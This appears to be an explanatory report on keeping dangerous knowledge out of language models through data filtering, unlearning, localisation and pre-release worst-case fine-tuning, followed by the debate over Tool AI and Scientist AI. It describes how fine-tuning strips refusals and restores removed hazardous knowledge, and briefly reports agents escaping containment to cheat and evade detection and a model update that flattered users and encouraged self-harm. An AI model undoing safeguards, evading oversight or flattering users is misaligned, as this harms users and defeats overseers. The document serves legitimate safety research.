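Small models can also beat much larger ones at tightly defined language tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested them on identifying how two things in a sentence are related, such as a cause and its effect. Fine-tuned small models scored 0.88 on a standard test, compared with 0.70 for leading general models without fine-tuning. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a model with 350 million weights beat several larger ones, including older versions of ChatGPT and Claude, at calling software tools in the correct format. Much of the work agents do consists of such tightly defined tasks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls that three agent frameworks make to large ones.

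Specialists do less well in medicine, where one case can draw on many kinds of knowledge. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), general models consistently beat medical ones, though the best of them, GPT-5.2, scored only 39.2%. *Medmarks* (2026) found that fine-tuned medical models usually beat the general models they came from, but that a newer general model could catch up. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a general model with eight billion weights and no medical tuning had the highest average score. Developers may therefore have to repeat the medical training on each new general model to keep a specialist ahead. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists still help to analyse particular kinds of medical data, and that combining them with general models gave the best results.

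Most of these specialised language models began as general models, so they may still be able to do tasks outside their specialty.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a general model on one subject can even improve it at others, particularly when the training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained only on algorithmic problems improved by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found that training a model to disprove false mathematical statements also improved its performance on standard maths tests, but only once reinforcement learning began, not while the model was imitating worked examples.

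Training a model on one subject improves its skills in others unevenly. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, programming and science improve when a model trains on other subjects, while logic, simulation and work with tables mostly need training of their own. The paper attributes this to the model's original training, which already contained a lot of mathematics, code and science for reinforcement learning to bring out. *When Domains Interact* (2026) likewise found that training on other subjects barely affected puzzle skills. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on maths alone raised average puzzle scores from 9.07% to as much as 24.08%, and made the models worse at coding.

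Nobody can yet predict these side effects reliably, so a record of fine-tuning on only one subject is poor evidence that a model is narrow. If original training explains the side effects, the skills most likely to improve unnoticed are those the general model had already partly learned.

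## Keeping a dangerous domain out of training

Most developers of general models want them to be broadly useful, but they may still want a model that helps with contracts, software and school biology and not with biological weapons. They can try to get one by removing the dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This is meant to make misuse harder, not to prevent loss of control.

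A model that never learned the material should have little hidden knowledge for a clever prompt or some fine-tuning to bring out, unlike a model trained to refuse. This matters most for open-weight models.

### Choosing what to delete

A modern training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers filter it in stages. First, a test that takes little compute, such as a keyword search, picks out candidates. Then a classifier, a small program trained on labelled examples, scores each candidate by how likely it is to be hazardous. Developers delete every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

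The classifier can miss a hazardous document or flag a harmless one, such as a paper on vaccines, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error at the cost of the other. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous. With invented but plausible error rates, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents deleted | Hazardous share of what was deleted |
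|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Medium | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Hazardous documents are so rare that even an accurate classifier deletes mostly harmless text, and a test on a small labelled sample can hide this. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are hazardous with the share of hazardous documents that the classifier catches, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The medium threshold would score 0.97 on a sample with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, but only 0.16 on the full million documents.

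Good test scores also misled researchers at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute counted names from a list. Another used a model trained on hazardous text and flagged any document that this model predicted unusually well. Since the researchers had no labelled documents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write hazardous and harmless examples. Sonnet, working from written instructions, classified these examples best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it on the whole training set would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94. When they added Sonnet as a second step, the filter stopped working, and a model trained on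 the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote.

The most thorough public study of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team had a language model list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need another look, and a classifier could then check the rest. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

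O'Brien and colleagues built two versions of the filter. The "strong" version skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a short final phase. The "weak" version differed only in the final phase, where it used the classifier and removed 4.96% of the documents. The researchers chose to delete this much because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text.

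### What filtered models still know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can get 46% right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

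The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking, a method applied after training, lowered scores slightly more. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. The filters had little effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

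Chen and colleagues got a much smaller effect. Their filter lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in chemistry, biology, programming or prose. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. But the unfiltered model did so poorly on these questions that there was little knowledge to remove. When they made the filter more aggressive, performance dropped mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

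Both teams built their filters partly from material linked to the WMDP test. O'Brien's list of terms came from a collection that WMDP's makers had assembled, and Chen's examples of hazardous text were answers to WMDP questions. So neither result shows how much hazardous knowledge the models kept outside the subjects WMDP covers.

### Resistance to further training

The stronger reason to filter is that missing knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times what the post-training methods achieved. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia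 articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the post-training methods, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The 10,000-step attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips and using about 0.06% as much text as the original training. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for very little money. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That might stop an individual, but a government could easily afford it. A better attack than theirs could also recover more.

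The filtered models could still use hazardous information given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right summary. A user who already has the passage could just read it, so the problem is more serious for a model that can search for passages itself. Adding circuit breaking to the filter blocked this use of the prompt, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. A company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers only.

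O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model false biology in place of the deleted facts. This often raised its scores on the hazard test. They think the fake documents made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Cutting less than a whole document

A long article on infectious disease may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. A flagged token can be masked, so that the model still reads it as context but isn't trained to predict it, or it can be removed from the text. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

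Filtering tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering documents did, while preserving more biology ability. The effect grew with model size. In the largest models, medical ability fell to what an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

Both kinds of filter depend on the labels being right. An alternative is to let the model learn the hazardous material in a part of the network that the developer can cut out afterwards. Cloud and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name gradient routing. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use a variant that works as follows:

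1. The developer reserves some of the network's weights for the hazardous subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled hazardous, only the reserved weights change.
3. When it trains on harmless text, the reserved weights are temporarily zero, so the other weights learn to manage without them.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The original method blocked the training signal at the neurons' outputs. According to Shilov and colleagues, this disturbed learning in the rest of the network and let more of the hazardous material leak into it. Their variant blocks updates to particular weights instead, which avoids much of that. They tested it by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, it was better than filtering at removing biology while keeping other knowledge. Restoring the lost knowledge took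 seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method.

Localisation has a practical advantage over filtering because one training run can produce both a full model for trusted users and a version for everyone else with the parameters for the dangerous domain removed. The developer still has to handle the hazardous text and protect the full model from theft.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The method starts with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, then trains new, removable experts on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, so that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts fades. The parts of the network that every token passes through stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge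 stored there would presumably remain.

### Removing hacking data from a very large model

The Chinese company Moonshot tried removing data on hacking, rather than biology, from the training of a model about 400 times the size of O'Brien's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as the company's earlier model Kimi K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. As this training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in a middle phase of training and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the version it meant to release but kept general programming.

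Moonshot then compared models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
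| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model kept 48 of the 57 points that the extra training had added to its score. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026.

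The result meets Moonshot's limited goal, but it offers almost nothing to someone who wants a model that cannot hack. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model stayed slightly behind DeepSeek's on this test, but would have overtaken it if Moonshot had included the security data in training. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, especially those looking after old software that few people check.

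### Facts and skills

After filtering, a small model could only guess the answers to questions about biological threats, but a large model was still very good at hacking. One likely reason for the difference is that the biology questions mostly test factual knowledge. A model can't work out by reasoning which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, so it has to have read the result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on this kind of knowledge because it is precise and appears in only a small share of documents.

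Exploiting a software flaw depends much more on skill. The flaw is in the code, so a model that understands programs well enough can find it without having read about hacking. A programmer fixing a crash and an attacker looking for a way in may both need to work out what happens when a program receives more data than it expects. If they need the same skill, removing it would also remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers. Training models only on algorithmic problems also improved their algebra, which suggests that reinforcement learning can carry a skill into a neighbouring subject.

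Moonshot's experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because it removed the security material late. K3.1 Pro inherited everything K3 had learned, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. The later coding practice may have taught the model to use security knowledge it already had, instead of letting it work out hacking from general programming. A cleaner test would remove security material from the start and then give the model the same coding practice.

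The tests were also very different. The biology models had to answer from memory, but Moonshot gave its model the source code and a hint. O'Brien's models did well too when the prompt contained the information they needed, so the tests, rather than the subjects, may explain some of the contrast between biology and hacking.

Filtering works less well on dispositions, such as a tendency to write insults or go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained with it. They suspect that a model can pick up such tendencies without precise knowledge, and may need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

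The boundary between facts and skills probably moves as models improve. An expert chemist may be able to work out from general principles how to make a compound that a student would have to look up. Similarly, a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, argues that an AI system that reasons like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. The models in the biology experiments were much too weak to test this. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering became more effective with model size is encouraging, but even their largest models were small by current standards. To find out whether a strong model lacks the deleted knowledge, an evaluator would have to give it ordinary textbooks and time to reason, then see how much of that knowledge it could reconstruct.

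## Unlearning, and how fine-tuning restores what was removed

Filtering training data only helps before a model is trained. If a finished model contains too much knowledge about dangerous pathogens, training a replacement on cleaner data could cost as much as the first attempt. Unlearning changes the finished model instead, which is cheaper. Current methods are good at lowering scores on dangerous questions, but a little fine-tuning usually restores most of the lost score.

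### How unlearning works

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. Further training worsens the model's performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) took its biology forget set from the scientific papers used to write its questions. Its retain set was general Wikipedia text, because training on harmless text about closely related subjects tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.

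The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from 2024. As a language model reads, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next layer, and these numbers represent the text. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless numbers for hazardous text. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the quantity that training minimises:

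*L* = average of ‖*h*(*f*) − *cu*‖² + α × average of ‖*h*(*r*) − *h*₀(*r*)‖²

*f* is a text from the forget set and *r* is one from the retain set. *h* is the output of one chosen layer in the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the output of the same layer in an untouched copy. The random direction *u* stays fixed throughout training, *c* sets how far to push *h* along it, and α sets how much the retain set counts. The double bars with a 2 stand for squared distance.

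Suppose the layer passes on only two numbers and *cu* is (6, 8). If a hazardous text produces (3, 4), the first term is (6 − 3)² + (8 − 4)² = 25, and training reduces it by moving the numbers towards (6, 8). If a harmless text used to produce (2, 1) and now produces (2, 2), the squared distance is 1, but with α at 100 the penalty is 100. Training therefore favours changes that move the numbers for hazardous text and barely move those for harmless text.

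The later layers then receive almost the same numbers for every hazardous question. Dang and colleagues show mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in each next word, so its answers are wrong or nonsensical. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on a model with seven billion weights. RMU lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its general-knowledge score fell by only one point.

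### Hiding an answer or removing the information

A model may score badly because the information has gone from its weights, or because it still has the information but no longer uses it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Their example is the year in which governments founded the World Health Organization, 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the model would have learned that instead, and its weights would be slightly different. After complete removal, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which of the two years the model had learned. In symbols:

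*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

*Y* is the answer, θ is the original weights, and *U* is the unlearning process. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely, *I* is 1 bit when the weights determine the answer and 0 when they give no information about it.

Nobody can calculate *I* for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They collected facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of separate events in the 20th century, and made a model with eight billion weights unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The 628 facts could not teach the model the other 157, so any improvement on those had to come from information still in the weights.

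They tried three methods: RMU, one that reverses ordinary training on the forget set, and one that trains the model on wrong answers. For each, they divided the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. This ratio was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced general performance by no more than 5%. Even unlearning that seriously damaged general performance often failed to remove the facts.

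The results differed for invented people's birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Since guessing among four options gives about 25%, that is close to complete removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to erase. Developers who test unlearning on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from the original training.

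A high score in this experiment is good evidence that the information survived, but a low score doesn't prove it is gone, because a different kind of retraining might recover it. The experiment also can't test skills such as programming, since practising one part of a skill helps with the others.

### Recovery after harmless training

Fine-tuning can restore hazardous knowledge even when the training text contains none. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text and found that ten examples brought back most of the lost score, and a thousand brought back all of it for every method they tried. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that this can happen by accident when someone adapts a model to an unrelated task. For example, a company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its customer emails might restore the knowledge without noticing.

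Researchers have designed unlearning methods to resist being undone by fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware training, for example, aims for weights at which the model stays bad at the forget set even after the small weight change that would best undo the unlearning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), it is about as robust as a method that simulates attacks during training and needs much more compute. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the more ambitious aim of protecting released weights against being trained to gain forbidden capabilities that the model has not yet learned.

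Claims that unlearning resists fine-tuning have often failed when other researchers tested them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In outside tests, the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and ordinary unlearning fails within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

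Part of the gap probably comes from how hard the testers try, because a defence that survives one set of fine-tuning settings may fail against another. The testing toolkit *TamperBench* (2026) automatically searches for the settings that make a model most harmful without ruining its general ability.

### Why restoration is cheap

Unlearning usually makes a small change to a large network. Łucki and colleagues traced much of RMU's effect to about 0.9% of the model's weights. The model can still process the questions and retains related information about biology, so fine-tuning has very little to restore.

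Further training also tends to restore what unlearning removed. Unlearning leaves the weights close to values at which the model answered correctly. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces errors fastest, so a few steps may be enough to return to those values.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) gives strong evidence that the old weights are responsible for the return of removed abilities. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to copy the same outputs. When all three trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The same thing happened when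 the researchers removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. Asking the models questions beforehand would not have revealed the difference, because they all gave nearly the same answers.

A model can also contain no information about the answers and still learn them in one step, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. For example, a network's last layer might give the same output for every question. The output then reveals nothing about the answers, but the earlier layers may already sort the questions so well that one adjustment to the last layer is enough. Deeb and Roger's definition therefore describes what a model has stored, and a certifier would need separate evidence about how quickly the model can learn.

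Rosati and colleagues also question whether filtering made the *Deep Ignorance* models resistant to fine-tuning. Different sets of weights can give the same outputs but learn at different speeds. The researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, then trained it briefly on WMDP questions. It then scored 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model (68.9%) and higher than the filtered model with its original weights (58.5%). They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to fine-tuning.

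That conclusion seems too strong. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model scored 45.3% before the rewriting and 54.0% after it, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. The rewriting therefore closed a little over half of the gap. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the training was far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Rewriting also worked in the opposite direction, making the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. This may matter more to a certifier, because a developer could use the same trick to make a model look resistant without removing anything.

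### Copying the model into fresh weights

If the old weights make relearning easy, a developer can try to leave them behind by distilling the model into a new network. Lee and colleagues found that when the new network started from random weights, an unlearned model passed on the wanted abilities but not the hidden ones. Their full method allows the developer to keep part of the old network:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method.
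2. Make a copy and damage it, by shrinking all its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged unlearned model.

The second step uses this formula:

new weights = (1 − *m*) × old weights + *m* × *b* × noise

The copy is undamaged when *m* is 0 and retains nothing of the old weights when *m* is 1. The value of *b* sets the strength of the noise. Raising *m* makes the final model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it takes more computing power. At its strongest, the method produced a model as resistant as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

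This is the best evidence that unlearning can be more than superficial. But for a leading model, 60–80% of the training cost is an enormous sum to spend on removing one subject. The method makes most sense for a company that already planned to distil its model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The languages and arithmetic in the main experiments were also easy to separate. Korean made up half the bilingual model's training text, whereas knowledge of dangerous pathogens is a tiny part of a normal training set and overlaps with ordinary biology.

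Lee and colleagues tested their method on the WMDP questions, using a model with two billion weights. They damaged the model only mildly and repaired it with text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. It relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than after ordinary unlearning, but its general knowledge score was 4.88% lower. Other robust methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the loss to the short repair, which is plausible but untested at full scale. The removable weights in *Beyond Data Filtering* avoid the need for repair, but they make the original training less efficient.

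### Stating removal as a price

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. It would therefore be more informative to state each claim of removal as a price: this much data and computing power restores this much of the lost score. The share restored is:

(score after fine-tuning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

Łucki and colleagues published recovery curves that can be used to work this out. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions before and after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples. The original model scored 64.4%.

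| Method | After removal | After ten examples | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (training to refuse) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

For RMU, the calculation is (61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 0.92. An honest label for this model would be that ten harmless examples restore 92% of the lost biology score, and 1,000 restore all of it. Ten examples undid more of RMU's effect than of DPO's, even though RMU was supposed to remove the knowledge and DPO was ordinary refusal training.

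The cost of restoring unlearned knowledge is *c*(*d*), the cost of extending a narrow system to a new domain, where *d* is a domain the model once knew. It can fall when somebody finds a more efficient method. The label should also include the kind of fine-tuning data, because harmless text is much easier to get than good material on biological threats.

The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of how hard it is to restore what was removed, because thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out. They also consider it unclear whether the difficulty of getting suitable data would stop anyone. Multiple-choice scores are a limited measure too, since a model that can answer such questions about biology may still be of little help in a laboratory.

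### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer can also assume a fixed budget for the attacker and measure how dangerous the model becomes. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who can spend millions of dollars on computing but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

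Further training easily brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline, so the first score alone would have badly misled a regulator about what the model could do.

Even so, the fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "high" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. gpt-oss was at most slightly better than other open-weight models of the time.

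The hacking results barely changed. The model had never refused those tasks, so refusals had not been lowering its score. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking puzzles.

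They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and OpenAI released it. They acknowledge several gaps in the test. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, but the team did not try putting those documents back. Their training sets were fairly small, and their agents used simple software. They also did not fine-tune the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

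A further weakness of judging a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available is that a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can still reach a very dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. The open-weight models of late 2026 are much stronger than gpt-oss, so the gpt-oss results are weak evidence about them. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar test before release.

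### What open and closed weights change

A company that keeps its weights private controls all fine-tuning, even if it lets customers adapt the model through an online service. It can inspect their data, test the adapted model and refuse to run it. It may also be able to redo the unlearning after fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes a method that does not resist full fine-tuning either, but the company can save the changes it makes to the weights and apply them again afterwards. In tests, this preserved the effect of the unlearning. Unlearning that is easy to undo can therefore still be useful to such a company, provided that nobody steals the weights.

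None of this works once the weights are public. When an update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, whose public weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

If restoring a dangerous skill to an open-weight model costs $50,000, that may put off most individuals. But only one person has to pay, because they can then publish the restored model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards.

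## Building systems that do not act on their own

Some researchers want a system that knows as much as possible but leaves the acting to people. This is the opposite of unlearning, which aims to remove a model's knowledge of one subject but leaves it able to act. A developer can try to build a model that has no goals of its own, or can restrict the permissions of a model that is good at acting. Neither kind of system acts on its own, but different changes would turn each of them into an agent.

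### The argument over Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the group had neglected an obvious design, which he called a tool. A tool calculates which action best achieves a stated aim, then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than people do, but it only displays the route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a much more general system could work the same way.

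Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that the comparison fails for complicated plans. A driver can judge a route at a glance because only a few things about it matter. A plan for curing a disease may have a vast number of effects, and the program must choose which ones to show. To choose well, it would need a good model of what people care about, and supplying that model is much of the problem that Tool AI was supposed to avoid. If it chose badly, the user could approve a plan without learning about its worst effect.

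Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both partly right. GPT-4 was close to what Karnofsky had described, since it was broad and useful but left it to users to act. Yudkowsky's doubts about relying on the user's judgement also have some support. Someone who gets a thousand lines of code from an AI system can check that the program runs and still miss a security flaw. The GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged self-harm did so through conversation alone.

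*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives two reasons to expect tools to lose out to agents. First, having a person review every decision makes a system slower and more expensive, so companies that use agents will beat those that use tools. Second, a system that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to learn from, which calculations to spend time on and which experiments to run, so it should become more intelligent than a system that passively receives data.

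The economic argument has held up well. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes the failure of an older prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody could credibly make them safe. Agents have spread even though some have behaved badly. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat at their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

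The evidence for the argument about learning is more mixed. Language models got most of their breadth from predicting text they had no part in choosing, and AlphaFold and the best AI weather models also learned passively. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, then made language models much better at mathematics and programming. A developer who forgoes reinforcement learning may therefore lose little performance in forecasting but a lot in skilled work that takes many steps.

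The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get everything they would want from a general agent without building one. Companies would instead develop many separate services, such as ones for translation, circuit design and creating new services. The essay *Thinking of tool AIs* reports his view that a service typically has limits on what it delivers, what resources it uses and how long it takes. A translation service that finishes a document and stops gains little from extra computers or from avoiding being switched off.

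The essay's example of a harmful non-agent is YouTube's recommendation system, which favours videos that keep people watching. With faster hardware and weaker-willed users, it could take up most of their day without resisting a shutdown. A time limit, after which it recommended only random videos, would prevent the worst of this but would leave people in echo chambers. Drexler's limits therefore address loss of control better than other harms. One reader replied that if YouTube took up most of people's day, it would become illegal, which would solve the problem.

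Developers have since put most of their effort into a few general models instead of many separate services. People often give these models limited jobs, such as fixing one bug, but the limits come from the request and the surrounding software. The same model can take on a much more open-ended project if asked.

### How Scientist AI would work

The most developed proposal for a system without goals is Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they are worried about. This is close to Aguirre's argument, but it splits autonomy into what a system can reach and what it is trying to do. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent,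 would have no goals, and could do nothing except estimate probabilities. It would work as follows:

1. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data. Each theory is a set of statements about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language.
2. Each theory gets a weight, which is higher if the theory fits the data well and is short.
3. A second component, the inference machine, receives a question and a possible answer. It estimates how likely the answer is under each theory, then averages these estimates using the weights.
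4. The system returns the resulting probability and keeps no memory of the question.

In symbols, with theory length measured in bits:

weight of a theory ∝ *P*(data | theory) × 2^(−length)

*P*(answer | question) = Σ weight × *P*(answer | question, theory)

The weights add up to 1. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival has to fit the data about 1,000 times better to get the same weight.

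Averaging the predictions of competing theories protects against overconfidence. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.6 gives a new chemical process a 1% chance of causing an explosion, and another with a weight of 0.4 gives it a 50% chance. The weighted average is about 21%. An ordinary network might learn only the first theory and output 1%, because standard training does not penalise it for leaving out an equally good explanation.

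Nobody can list every possible theory, so in practice both components would be neural networks that approximate these calculations. The inference machine could be trained on imaginary cases generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network and many practice games. They also planned a quicker version, which would fine-tune an existing language model to estimate the risk of other systems' actions and block the dangerous ones. This guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks.

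### What LawZero has added

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists. The most detailed account of the system so far is a safety case that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets two conditions on training.

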